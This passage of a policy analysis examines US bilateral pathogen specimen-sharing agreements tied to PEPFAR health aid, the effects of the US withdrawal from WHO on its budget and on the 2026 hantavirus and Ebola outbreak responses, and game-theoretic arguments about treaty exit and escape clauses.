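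The sharing of specimens has stronger legal protection than the aid. The State Department publishes the specimen agreements in its treaty series, with the date each entered into force. The memorandum setting out the aid does not bind the United States, according to South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025).

### What a partner has to share, and what it gets

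The plan became public in November 2025 through a leaked template, described in Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens*. Under the State Department's *Memorandum of Understanding* template, partner countries would provide specimens and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens within five days of detection. They would do this for 25 years in return for five years of aid.

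The U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) sets a slightly looser deadline, because the five days start when the partner receives an American request. The difference may be small in practice, because the memorandum also sets a target of notifying the United States, which could then request specimens immediately, within a day of detecting an outbreak.

Suppose Ruritania signs the model agreement and its doctors find a new virus. Once it receives a request, Ruritania must start sending specimens, sequences and related data. The US government may pass them to as many as ten American companies or institutions that can help develop tests, vaccines or treatments. If one of them makes a vaccine "primarily" from Ruritania's material, the US government will put Ruritania's request "immediately behind" American domestic need and make its "best efforts" to offer a price no higher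 than its own. All of this depends on available funds and American law, and the company has no obligations to Ruritania.

A place in line directly behind the United States could be valuable to a small country, since a factory might fill its whole order in a few days. But US domestic need could last many months in a pandemic. Public Citizen also points out that vaccines often combine material from several sources, which would let the US government argue that none came "primarily" from Ruritania.

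The signed texts vary. The table compares the template to the State Department's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) with Nigeria and the corresponding agreements with Lesotho, Mozambique, Malawi, Eswatini and Cameroon.

| | Deadline after a US request | Length | American recipients outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 5 days | 25 years | Up to 10 |
| Lesotho | 5 days | 5 years | Up to 10 |
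| Nigeria | 5 days | 5 years, renewable for 5 more | No limit, but written notice each time |
| Mozambique | 8 working days, with national approval first | 5 years | No limit, but written notice each time |
| Malawi | 7 days | 7 years | Up to 10, with written notice each time |
| Eswatini | 7 days | 10 years | Up to 10 |
| Cameroon | 5 days | 10 years, renewable | Up to 10 |

All six governments cut the 25-year period to ten years or fewer. Nigeria also won a promise that the United States would "facilitate donation" of products made from Nigerian specimens, though the United States may pay for them out of the aid already in Nigeria's memorandum. Under the Malawian and Cameroonian texts, the United States still owes any benefits due for past specimens after the agreement ends.

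Cameroon accepted a restriction that is not in the template. If it has too little of a specimen to share with the United States and cannot collect more, it must not give that specimen to any other country or outside organization. Both governments must agree that the quantity is insufficient, and the text calls such cases "exceptionally rare".

### How side deals erode a collective bargain

Countries that supply pathogens are using the PABS annex to ask jointly for vaccines in return. A government that already gets specimens through its own deals has less reason to join, and so do its companies. Under the annex, an American vaccine maker that wants the virus circulating in Ruritania might have to sign a contract with WHO and set aside part of its output. If Ruritania has a specimen agreement with the United States, the company can ask the US government for the virus instead, without owing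 any doses in return. Public Citizen expects that companies could seek to be chosen as recipients.

The suppliers also lose bargaining power. The South Centre warned in December 2025 that if several African countries signed, the continent might lose the leverage to demand standard contracts with drug makers. A few signatures could be enough to cause this, since a company needs only one source.

Each government may nevertheless be right to sign. Malawi receives all the aid in its own memorandum but bears only a small part of the damage to the annex, because that damage is spread across every country that would have received vaccines. Once its neighbours have signed, refusing achieves even less. That makes it hard for the African countries to refuse together, even if all of them would prefer that nobody signed.

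The memoranda may also hinder Knowledge Ecology International's proposal to make a WHO contract a condition of selling pandemic products. The template commits partners to accept approval by the US Food and Drug Administration as "a sufficient basis" for using a product in an outbreak. Most of the countries covered in Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Global Health Agreements* kept that provision, though some added references to their own laws. A regulator that had accepted the provision would have trouble also requiring a WHO contract.

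African governments have so far shown little sign of lowering their demands. More than 80% of the Africa Group's members reportedly supported its federated model in July 2026, when at least eleven of them had signed specimen agreements. The deals did not cause the American absence from the talks, because President Trump had ordered it eight months before Rubio introduced the strategy. But they may leave a later president with less to gain from joining. Any effect on the countries that supply specimens may show only in the final compromise, and governments were still holding informal consultations in Geneva in early December 2026, according to Patnaik (2026) in *A Closer Look*.

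### Can a country share with both Washington and WHO?

The usual reply to these objections is that the agreements do not forbid countries from sharing the same pathogens with WHO. South Centre and Public Citizen, both critics of the deals, accept this. Cameroon's rule on scarce specimens is a narrow exception.

Countries remain free to share with WHO mostly because nothing in the agreements forbids it. A clause headed "Other Sharing Permitted" seems to cover only other agreements between the same two governments. Another clause states that taking part in multilateral arrangements "shall not prejudice" compliance with the American agreement, so a country may give WHO what it likes as long as the United States also gets what it asked for. South Centre fears that WHO's laboratories would in practice get specimens later, because health ministries would have to follow two sets of reporting rules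 and their aid would depend on only one.

The design of the annex determines whether a country could keep both commitments. The American agreements could coexist with the European Union's hybrid model, but not with the Africa Group's proposed ban on sharing outside the system. At least eleven African governments have promised Washington something that their own group's proposal would forbid, unless negotiators write an exception.

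Public Citizen suggests that these governments agree to always put pathogen information in common databases rather than send it to Washington. This would have limited benefit, because under the model text a partner may use a public database instead of direct sharing only "if requested by the U.S. Government", and a database cannot hold a physical specimen.

Another reply is that the aid is large and available now. To a health minister with patients on HIV treatment, this year's medicines may reasonably matter more than a claim on vaccines in a future pandemic, under a treaty that nobody can sign yet. But the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, calculates that countries that signed the deals face an average cut of 58% in American health funding compared with the 2024 fiscal year.

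The US government argues that direct deals work better. The State Department told ProPublica that it needs the data to improve health in partner countries and to keep Americans safe. The government has a point about specimens. South Centre acknowledges that no international obligation currently requires states to hand them over, and the annex that might create one is late. The administration also says that requiring governments to contribute will make them self-reliant. In NPR's *October 1 ushered in a new era in U.S. foreign aid* (2026), the analyst Jocilyn Estes sees merit in that idea.

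These are good arguments for faster sharing and larger national health budgets, but not for giving American companies specimens without any obligation to supply vaccines in return. There is also little evidence yet that the new approach works better. Emily Bass, a consultant to Physicians for Human Rights, told Cullinan that services were weaker than a year earlier and that HIV testing had fallen, though the 2025 aid freeze may account for much of that.

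### Governments that said no

Zimbabwe rejected $367 million, calling the terms "inequitable", and Ghana turned down $109 million over data privacy, according to the physician and journalist Céline Gounder. Namibia also refused a deal, and Cullinan identifies American demands for sensitive health data as the main obstacle in all three cases. Zimbabwe did not lose all American support by refusing. Think Global Health lists it among the first ten countries to receive lenacapavir, a new HIV prevention drug that the United States and the Global Fund are buying for poorer countries.

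Kenya signed a memorandum but says it did not sign a specimen agreement. It will share outbreak data on request if its regulators approve and the data concern work that the United States supports, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. Kenya's High Court then suspended the deal, citing the country's Data Protection Act among other laws. The legal challenge was still open in September 2026. The suspension does not seem to have ended the programme, since US officials at an AIDS conference that summer were still presenting plans to include Kenyan technical partners.

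Zambia held out longest. Washington would succeed only by showing that it was willing to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale", according to a leaked State Department memo quoted in JURIST's *US to exchange health aid for access to surveillance data*. Zambia signed in October 2026, after the United States had agreed to remove the clauses on specimens and patient data. Zambia's health minister, Roma Chilengi, told Zimba (2026, *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*) that "the Government will not be sharing any specimens with the United States".

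The United States is to provide $1.52 billion of the $2.49 billion Zambian package over five years. Zambian officials had mentioned a total of $3.6 billion earlier that week, and it isn't clear whether the missing clauses had anything to do with the lower total. Public Citizen says a draft memorandum made mining rights a condition of funding, but Chilengi denies that any draft did. The two governments will negotiate over minerals separately.

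Tanzania's health minister says that his country did not sign a specimen agreement either. Tanzania, Kenya and Nigeria have the three largest packages, so two of the three went ahead without one. The United States is evidently willing to sign aid agreements without getting specimens. Smaller countries may find it harder to insist on changes, and Lesotho's agreement matches the template in almost everything except its length. Gounder observes that the countries that pushed back had stronger courts, data protection laws or civil society groups.

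### How long are the deals likely to last?

Funding is the weakest part of the deals. American money for 18 of the partner countries is due to fall by 59% from past levels by 2030, according to Public Citizen, and the template makes each year's amount "subject to the availability of funds". Emanuel (2026) asks how the Congress elected in November 2026 will respond, in *Trump's global health strategy is emerging. What will the Democratic Congress say?* Congress could vote for more money, but the administration has already left large sums of appropriated health funding unspent. The next president takes office in January 2029, almost two years before most of the memoranda end, and could drop them without breaking a treaty.

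Partner countries may also fail to meet their commitments. Kenny (2026), in *Protecting the Client in US Global Health Agreements*, supports moving health services onto national budgets but thinks the memoranda overestimate how quickly the poorest countries can do it. He thinks many governments signed under financial duress and cannot credibly promise the spending. If Uganda misses its target, the United States may cut its funding by two dollars for every dollar of the shortfall. Domestic courts are another risk, given the constitutional challenge in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Kenyan case.

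The specimen agreements depend heavily on that aid. While a memorandum is in force, the text gives the partner no right to withdraw from only the specimen agreement. Once the memorandum ends, either side can withdraw with six months' to a year's notice. Lesotho's agreement expires in January 2031 anyway, just after the aid ends. Cameroon's and Eswatini's run until January 2036, but both governments could leave by the end of 2031.

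The United States can enforce the agreements by reducing aid, but this threat weakens as the aid declines. Once the aid has declined, the agreements provide only for consultations, and a partner that stopped answering requests would risk little under them. The United States would keep the right to use any specimens it had already received.

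## What stopped and what continued after the United States left?

WHO proposed deep budget cuts within ten weeks of President Trump's order to leave, while the United States was still indisputably a member. It has since lost about a quarter of its staff posts. American and WHO scientists still work together, but have less contact than before. Two outbreaks in spring 2026, of hantavirus on a cruise ship and of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), tested how well warnings reached a government that had stopped taking part in WHO. American officials may have learned of the Ebola outbreak several days later because the United States was no longer a member, but the virus had probably been spreading for weeks before WHO itself heard of it.

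### A budget cut within ten weeks

The United States had been WHO's largest funder, providing about 18% of its money, according to The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows* (2025). Dues were the smaller part, at about $130 million a year. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) puts voluntary payments for particular programmes at $200 million to $400 million a year. No treaty required the voluntary payments, so most of the money WHO lost was money any member could have withheld without leaving.

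The Star puts the total at $958 million for 2024–25, while Petrie-Flom Center's *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026) puts it at $751.5 million, based on WHO data updated to December 2025. Unpaid dues may explain some of the difference.

When Trump signed the withdrawal order in January 2025, WHO was planning a 2026–27 base budget of $5.3 billion to cover its regular programmes, but not emergency appeals. The Executive Board lowered the plan to $4.9 billion in February. By the end of March, a staff memo proposed $4.2 billion, 21% below the original plan, as Fidelity's *WHO proposing to cut jobs and slash budget by a fifth* reports. The World Health Assembly approved that figure in May. The 21% compares two plans, so it doesn't mean actual spending fell by a fifth.

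Other governments were also reducing their aid, so the American exit was not the only reason for WHO's cut. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that global health aid fell 21% between 2024 and 2025. American funding fell 67%, and Germany, the United Kingdom and France each cut their bilateral health aid by roughly a third to a half. Most of that money never passed through WHO, but the same finance ministries also decide on contributions to WHO. WHO would probably have had to make some cuts even if the United States had stayed.

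In November 2025, WHO told its members that it expected to have 2,371 fewer staff by June 2026 than the 9,401 it had in January 2025. Of these, 1,089 would leave through natural attrition and WHO would end the employment of the other 1,282 (Ravelo, 2025, *WHO to lose nearly 2,400 jobs by mid-2026*). The workforce was 8,569 in 2025, according to Think Global Health, so if the forecast was right, most of the loss must have come in 2026.

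These figures leave out consultants. Health Policy Watch found one unit with two fixed staff and more than two dozen consultants or people on contracts of under 60 days, and a staff member said there was no sign of a similar reduction among consultants. The number of people working for WHO has therefore probably fallen by less than a quarter. Still, UN News (2026) lists less technical support and slower programmes among the immediate consequences of the cuts.

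### Pledges and payments

The most dependable replacement for American funding is a 20% increase in every member's dues, which the Assembly approved in May 2025. WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) records that a working group of member states had already agreed on the increase as the second step in a gradual rise, so it was not a response to the American exit. Governments that were cutting aid elsewhere could have dropped the increase but kept it.

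The increase should bring in about $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. That is roughly a fifth to a quarter of what the United States had been giving, depending on which total is right. Donors pledged another $210 million that month for WHO's work from 2025 to 2028.

China's pledge of $500 million over five years got more attention, but much of it may not be extra money. The Chinese mission in Geneva said it would include higher dues, some voluntary funding and support for projects through China's own development fund (Bernama's *China Pledges US$500M to World Health Organisation Over Next 5 Years* (2025)). China's dues have risen by $50 million a year, to about $138 million. Over five years, that increase would total $250 million, half the pledge. Pete Baker of the Center for Global Development told The Star that he thinks the pledge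 mainly refers to dues. Adding it to the general increase would count some of the same money twice. China's voluntary donations in 2025 were only $3 million, and as of June 2026 it was unclear from public records how much of the pledge China had paid.

WHO has nevertheless closed much of the gap in its smaller budget. The shortfall for 2026–27 was $1.7 billion in May 2025 and $1.06 billion that November, according to GMA News. In May 2026, Tedros, WHO's Director-General, told the Assembly that 90% of the base budget was funded, which would leave about $420 million unfunded. Health Policy Watch reports that the European Union spoke of a 15% gap at the same Assembly. Some of the money counted as funded may not have arrived yet, since donors often pay over several years.

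In 2025 WHO spent $3.4 billion and took in $3.1 billion. It covered the difference from its reserves. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* therefore predicts further cuts. Tedros disagreed in September 2026, saying that WHO was not in crisis and no new wave of cuts was coming (RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026)). He may be right, because many of the savings from the job losses came only after 2025, but he has an interest in reassuring donors and staff.

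Donors also choose what most of the money is for. Of the $2.5 billion in pledges that WHO used for its programme budget, only 8% was fully flexible or tied to a broad theme, according to Think Global Health. If a donor pays for polio vaccination, WHO can't use the money to replace an American grant for outbreak investigators. Dues don't have this restriction, and Tedros wants to increase them further in 2027, 2029 and 2031 until they cover half the base budget. That would make WHO less vulnerable to a donor changing its mind, though a member can also stop paying dues, as the United States has done.

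### Flu strains and scientific contact

When the US government declared its exit complete, it said that all its funding and staffing of WHO initiatives had ended, but Fletcher found at least one exception to the break. In 2025, scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, took part in WHO's consultation on which influenza strains the next seasonal vaccines should cover. A senior health official said in January 2026 that such limited engagement might continue at the February session.

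The Infectious Diseases Society of America expected a more complete withdrawal. It said that the United States would no longer take part in WHO's influenza network, which would make it harder to match vaccines to circulating strains (CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*). The official's comment suggests that the government saw the same risk. Both sides have a practical reason to keep exchanging flu data. The United States, for its part, needs to know every year which viruses are circulating abroad.

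The administration also barred CDC employees from writing papers with WHO staff, according to Gounder (2026), and has at times restricted CDC scientists from talking to their foreign counterparts (Stobbe 2026, *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*). By May 2026, WHO's advisory group on viruses with pandemic potential had no CDC member (Miami Herald). American scientists can still call colleagues they know, but where contact depends on case-by-case permission, the government can withdraw that permission at any time.

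### Who knew about the 2026 outbreaks, and when

WHO learned of the hantavirus and Ebola outbreaks three days apart. The table gives the date of each step, including the earliest date by which the CDC is known to have heard.

| | Hantavirus on the cruise ship | Ebola in the DRC |
|---|---|---|
| First known patient falls ill | 6 April | 24 April |
| WHO receives a report | 2 May | 5 May |
| Laboratory confirms the virus | 2 May | 15 May |
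| First public announcement | 4 May | 15 May |
| CDC knows | By 5 May | 14 May |

### Hantavirus on the MV Hondius

The MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged ship, left the Argentine port of Ushuaia on 1 April 2026. A passenger fell ill on 6 April and died within a week, but nobody identified hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents, until 2 May. That day the United Kingdom's focal point under the International Health Regulations (IHR) reported the cluster to WHO (WHO, 2026). The Dutch focal point also notified Argentina's that day, according to an Argentine health ministry statement reprinted by Outbreak News Today (2026).

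Argentina's departure from WHO does not seem to have delayed the response. It was unclear whether Argentina should report to WHO or to its regional organization, but this didn't delay the first alert because the British had already sent one. Argentina's focal point then helped WHO retrace the route of the first two patients, who had travelled through Argentina, Chile and Uruguay before boarding. The ministry also promised viral genetic material and supplies for about 2,500 tests to laboratories in Spain, Senegal, South Africa, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The virus was the Andes strain, which Argentine laboratories know well.

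On 7 May Tedros said he thought Argentina and the United States would reconsider leaving. Argentina's health ministry replied that the country could work with others without belonging to WHO, and accused WHO of using the outbreak to pressure it over a sovereign decision (Zol FM). The ministry was partly right about cooperation, but much of that cooperation ran through the IHR system, which WHO coordinates. A harder test of such cooperation would be an outbreak inside Argentina that the government had an economic reason not to disclose and that no British or Dutch official was there to report first.

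It is less clear how quickly WHO now alerts the United States. Daniel Jernigan, a former head of the CDC's centre for emerging diseases, said that WHO no longer notifies the agency at once about new threats, Live Science reports. But Arizona's health department was told on 5 May that a resident had been on the cruise ship linked to the hantavirus cluster, and Stobbe reports that its officials learned of the traveller's return from the CDC. Any delay in reaching the agency was therefore three days at most. WHO had also made its report, *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026), public on 4 May.

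Six Americans left the ship at Saint Helena on 24 April, eight days before the diagnosis, so an earlier alert from WHO would not have reached them before they disembarked. By 7 May, WHO representatives were saying they spoke to the CDC every day.

The CDC was slow to inform the American public. Its first statement came on 6 May, more than four hours after the medical news site MedPage Today reported that states were monitoring returned passengers. According to The Intercept (2026), the CDC also failed to warn New York's health authorities about an exposed passenger with a home in Manhattan, although it alerted other states. WHO membership would not have fixed that failure, because it was between American agencies.

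Critics compare the CDC's performance with its response to the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship with a large COVID-19 outbreak in Japan in 2020. The agency sent staff to the port, helped evacuate Americans, shared genetic data and quickly published its findings. The United States was then a full member of WHO, but the CDC also had thousands more employees. Layoffs since then have affected even its ship sanitation programme. The layoffs seem to explain the slow start better than the withdrawal does, especially since WHO was still willing to talk to the agency.

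The outbreak ended with 13 cases and three deaths, according to WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026), and none occurred in the United States. Even the Andes strain does not spread easily between people, so a few lost days did little harm, but the same delay could have mattered a great deal with a virus like the one that causes COVID-19.

### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo

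WHO heard of a suspected Ebola outbreak nine days before the CDC did. Think Global Health (2026) reports that WHO received word on 5 May and waited for laboratory tests before announcing the outbreak. A CDC official said the agency learned of it on 14 May, according to Michigan Public's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026). Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, found this strange because the CDC used to be "the first or second call" in such cases.

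The CDC says that the health ministries of the DRC and Uganda told it as soon as they had confirmed cases (CDC 2026). If so, the agency's direct relationships worked, but it learned of the outbreak only once cases were confirmed, while WHO had suspected one more than a week earlier. American staff inside WHO might have learned of that suspicion. This is the best evidence in either outbreak that the United States lost some warning by leaving. It is still only suggestive, because the CDC had about 25 people in its DRC office who could have learned of the suspicion without WHO's help, and cuts to the agency may have made that less likely.

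Nine more days' notice probably would not have changed much locally either, because identifying the disease took most of that time. The patients had Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola that the usual local tests do not reliably detect, and samples had to travel from Ituri Province, where there is armed conflict, to the national laboratory in Kinshasa. CDC staff had helped transport and analyse samples in the past, and their involvement might have saved some time, but that help depended more on staff and money than on US membership.

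The longer delay came before anyone told WHO. When the Congolese government announced the outbreak, there were already 246 suspected cases and 65 suspected deaths, more than in any previous Ebola outbreak at that stage. The CDC later estimated that the first infection had occurred around 1 April. Because WHO didn't know about the outbreak in April, the United States would not have learned of it from WHO that month, even as a member.

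It is unclear whether American cuts caused that delay. Jeremy Konyndyk, who ran the disaster assistance office of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) under President Obama, thinks they badly weakened the system for detecting disease. USAID had staff across the DRC who could pick up reports of unusual illness, but the Trump administration closed its mission there in 2025. Relief workers in conflict areas often noticed outbreaks too. By Konyndyk's figures, humanitarian funding in the DRC fell from over $900 million in Biden's last year to $179 million in the first year of Trump's second term. The State Department denies that changes to USAID hurt its ability to respond to Ebola.

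Konyndyk, a critic of the administration, accepts that it is difficult to know whether the aid cuts caused the late reporting. The rare virus, the fighting and the poor roads might have caused the delay by themselves. Countries also responded late to earlier outbreaks, when USAID was intact and the United States was a full member of WHO. The West African outbreak announced in March 2014 went on to kill more than 11,000 people. WHO took longer to declare an international emergency in the Congolese outbreak of 2018–20 than in any of the others that Think Global Health compared.

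The withdrawal from WHO may have contributed indirectly, because the loss of American money helped shrink WHO's emergencies division. But other donors also cut their funding to WHO, and the US administration cut aid, reduced the CDC and left WHO all within about a year. To separate these causes, researchers would need something like an outbreak in a country where American aid, unlike in the DRC, had stayed the same.

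The response was quick once the outbreak was public. WHO declared an international emergency on 16 May, a day after the laboratory result, according to WHO Africa (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Gates Foundation soon pledged help, and the CDC offered the DRC more experts. Some of this support may not have been firm. On 28 May the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, said that early pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in a week.

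Six months later, the outbreak was still an international emergency and cases had more than doubled in the previous three months, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026). Bundibugyo virus had no approved vaccine or treatment when the outbreak began, so it is hard to tell how much of the outbreak a better-funded WHO could have prevented.

### Quick to lose, slow to rebuild

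WHO's members approved the smaller budget four months after Trump's order, and the staff cuts took about seventeen months. Nearly two years after the order, the members still haven't formally recognized that the United States has left.

A notice period should give an organization time to adjust while the departing member keeps paying. The United States paid no dues for 2025, so WHO had to adjust without that money. The dispute over whether the exit was legal did not result in any payment.

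Even if a later president dropped the withdrawal notice, WHO would have to recruit and train replacements for the staff it had dismissed, and it could not safely do so until Congress approved new funding. Rejoining would also do little for disease detection in eastern Congo, where the United States had relied on USAID staff and relief workers whose funding was separate from its WHO membership.

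## Why do states put exit clauses in treaties?

States put exit clauses in treaties mainly because they are more willing to join a treaty they can leave, and they may accept heavier duties under it. The drawback comes later, if a government uses the clause. The Pandemic Agreement has an exit clause, but the WHO Constitution does not. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have worked out when an exit clause helps cooperation and when it undermines it, though mostly for trade and the environment rather than health.

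### Exit as insurance

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) compares withdrawal clauses, which most legal scholars had regarded as boilerplate, to an insurance policy. When a government ratifies a treaty, it can't know how burdensome its duties will be in ten years or whether the benefits will appear. An exit clause lets the state leave lawfully if the treaty turns out badly. Without one, a cautious government might stay out, or agree only to duties too light to regret.

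Exit clauses are a common form of insurance for states. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70% of the agreements in a random sample have withdrawal provisions. Only about 6% have no withdrawal clause, escape clause (which lets states temporarily suspend their duties) or expiry date. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, a chapter of the same book, she argues that states fit such provisions to the problem they face, because the details vary too much for a standard template.

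Helfer draws a similar conclusion from the variety of exit clauses, but acknowledges that negotiators sometimes include them out of habit. The Pandemic Agreement may be an example, since its two waiting periods are the same as those in the 2003 tobacco treaty and seem copied rather than designed for it. An easy exit also doesn't guarantee demanding duties, as most of the Agreement's important ones are heavily qualified.

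An exit clause can encourage governments to leave whenever a duty becomes inconvenient, much as insurance can encourage risk-taking. Their partners, expecting this, may invest less. A country has little reason to build an expensive laboratory for a shared network that could lose its main funder next year. But if leaving is too hard, some states won't join, and others will stay and break the rules. Helfer concludes that negotiators need to set the difficulty of leaving somewhere in between, but doubts that they can do so precisely.

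The risk from withdrawal is greatest when one side has to perform first. For example, a host government could leave an investment treaty and seize a factory that a foreign investor has already built. Many investment treaties therefore bar withdrawal for ten years and keep protecting existing investments after the treaty ends. Pathogen sharing has the same problem, because a country hands over a virus months before there is any vaccine to share. Contracts between WHO and manufacturers would help, since they would not end when a government left the treaty.

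Helfer also asks why a government would leave a treaty openly when it could stay and quietly cheat. A government that cheats keeps its vote and committee seats, and weak monitoring may never expose it. One answer is that publicly threatening to leave gives a government bargaining power, especially during the notice period, when other members still have time to offer concessions. So a government may give notice without having decided to leave.

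### Staying or leaving, in numbers

Suppose cooperation under a treaty is worth 3 a year to Ruritania, after costs. If Ruritania leaves, it gets 5 in the first year, because it stops contributing but still benefits from what the others provide. After that, the others stop cooperating with it, and it gets 1 a year.

Whether leaving pays depends on how much the government cares about the future. Let d be the value it puts on a benefit next year, as a fraction of the same benefit now. A patient government might have a d of 0.9, and one that thinks mostly about this year might have a d of 0.3. A benefit two years away counts for d², and so on, which gives these totals:

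- **Staying:** 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)
- **Leaving:** 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Ruritania stays if 3/(1 − d) is at least 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. If Ruritania leaves, it gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later year, so it stays only if the government values next year at least half as much as this year.

James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* describes the standard view that the threat of retaliation deters cheating if future dealings are likely enough. Political scientists call this effect the shadow of the future.

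Treaty drafters could try to keep Ruritania from withdrawing by including a notice period or an exit fee. The table shows what Ruritania would receive each year.

| Ruritania's choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leave at once | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave after one year's notice | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Leave at once and pay a fee of 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With a one-year notice period, Ruritania gets 3 in the first year whatever it decides. From the second year on, it faces the same choice as before. The total for staying is 3 + d × 3/(1 − d), and the total for leaving is 3 + d × [5 + d/(1 − d)]. The first-year 3 and the d multiplying the later payoffs cancel out, so the threshold is still 0.5. A government with a d of 0.4 would still gain by leaving, but the notice period reduces its gain from about 0.67 to 0.27.

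A one-year notice period only delays a state's exit, unless the government or its reasons for leaving change during that year. The United States stayed in WHO after giving notice in 2020 because a new president took office before the year was up and cancelled the notice.

This result assumes that the other members don't act on the warning. If they spent the year preparing to cut Ruritania off on the day it left, it would get 1 instead of 5 in its first year outside, and even an impatient government would do better to stay. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock, 2020) cites earlier theory that withdrawal clauses with long notice periods can partly offset free-riding (enjoying what others provide without contributing). One reason could be that the other members use the time to prepare. But a notice period delays nothing if the government stops complying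 on the day it gives notice.

An exit fee of 2 cancels the whole first-year gain from leaving. Ruritania would get 3 in the first year whether it stayed or left, but less in every later year if it left. Staying is therefore better for any government that cares about the future at all, and a government with a d of zero gains nothing by leaving.

But the fee deters only a government that expects to pay it. If Ruritania thinks there is an even chance that nobody will collect, the expected fee is 1 and the threshold is one third. If it is sure that nobody will collect, the threshold returns to 0.5. The payment condition Congress had set did not deter the United States from declaring itself out of WHO in January 2026 with its dues unpaid.

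### Why escape should cost something

Sometimes a government needs relief from a treaty obligation for a year or two but doesn't want to give up the treaty. Most trade agreements have an escape clause that lets a country suspend a concession without breaking or leaving the agreement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, a country that used the escape clause to protect an industry had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt or face equivalent retaliation.

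*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models trade agreements between governments that can't predict how strongly firms at home will demand protection. In the model, if an escape clause is too easy to use, governments use it all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too hard to use, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether.

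Both failures can occur in the Ruritania example. If its d is 0.6, Ruritania is patient enough to stay in a normal year. But suppose that in an unexpected bad year, complying yields −1 instead of 3. Over all years, complying is now worth 3.5 and leaving 6.5, so Ruritania leaves.

An escape clause would let Ruritania take the 5 for one year, accept a penalty and then return to normal cooperation. If the penalty is 2.5, escaping is worth 7 in total, which is more than leaving, so Ruritania stays in the treaty. If the penalty is 4, escaping is worth only 5.5, so Ruritania leaves. If the penalty is 1, it would escape every year, because even in a normal year it gets 4 by escaping and 3 by complying. For this government, the penalty has to be between 2 and 3. A more patient government would accept a higher penalty to stay in.

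A government can exaggerate the domestic pressure it faces to use an escape clause, because only it knows how strong that pressure is. Bagwell and Staiger (2005) study this problem in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. One solution is to limit how soon a country can use the clause again, so that using it now means giving up the option later.

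Escape clauses may also make agreements easier to reach. Rosendorff and Milner cite Fearon's argument that governments bargain harder over a deal they expect to last, because they will have to live with its terms for longer. An escape clause makes the original terms matter less. The talks on the PABS annex may suffer from this kind of hard bargaining, since each side is negotiating rules for every future pandemic.

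The Pandemic Agreement's qualifying phrases have a similar effect to an escape clause that parties can use without a penalty. A party that considers a measure inappropriate can skip it without compensating anyone or waiting for a bad year. Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning implies that governments will do so often.

### Who would punish a state for leaving?

Ruritania's payoff drops from 5 to 1 only if the other members stop cooperating with it, and no world government can make them do that. The economist Scott Barrett has therefore studied self-enforcing agreements, which hold together because no member gains by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he finds in two models that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

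Punishment often hurts the countries that carry it out. If Ruritania leaves a treaty, the remaining members may all prefer to carry on as before, and Ruritania can foresee this. A large membership doesn't always prevent full cooperation, however. Barrett (1998) argues in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that three countries are too many on some problems, while even 200 are few enough on others.

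Whether negotiators can safely offer an easy exit depends largely on whether members can keep a treaty's benefits to themselves. Helfer thinks an easy exit is safe in trade agreements, because members can deny lower tariffs to a country that leaves. He contrasts these with environmental treaties, whose benefits reach everyone, so a state that leaves can free-ride.

Health agreements provide both kinds of benefit. WHO could refuse a non-member a share of its vaccines, but it publishes outbreak reports for everyone, and hiding them would put members at risk because an outbreak in a country without warning can spread to them. Suppose Ruritania kept enough of these open benefits to get 2.5 a year after leaving, instead of 1. It would then stay only if d were at least 0.8. If it got 3, the same as a member, it would always leave.

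Punishing only the members who break a treaty's rules is not enough, because those members can leave. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions might do both, but he warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. In a pandemic, restricting trade with a country that has left could also interrupt the supply of medicines the remaining members need.

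### Does good compliance mean that a treaty works?

States comply with most of their treaties, and scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded from this that punishment matters little. They attribute most violations to unclear texts, governments that lack the means to comply, or social and economic changes outside governments' control, so they recommend offering help and settling disputes. Their explanation fits the gaps in poorer countries' core capacities under the International Health Regulations.

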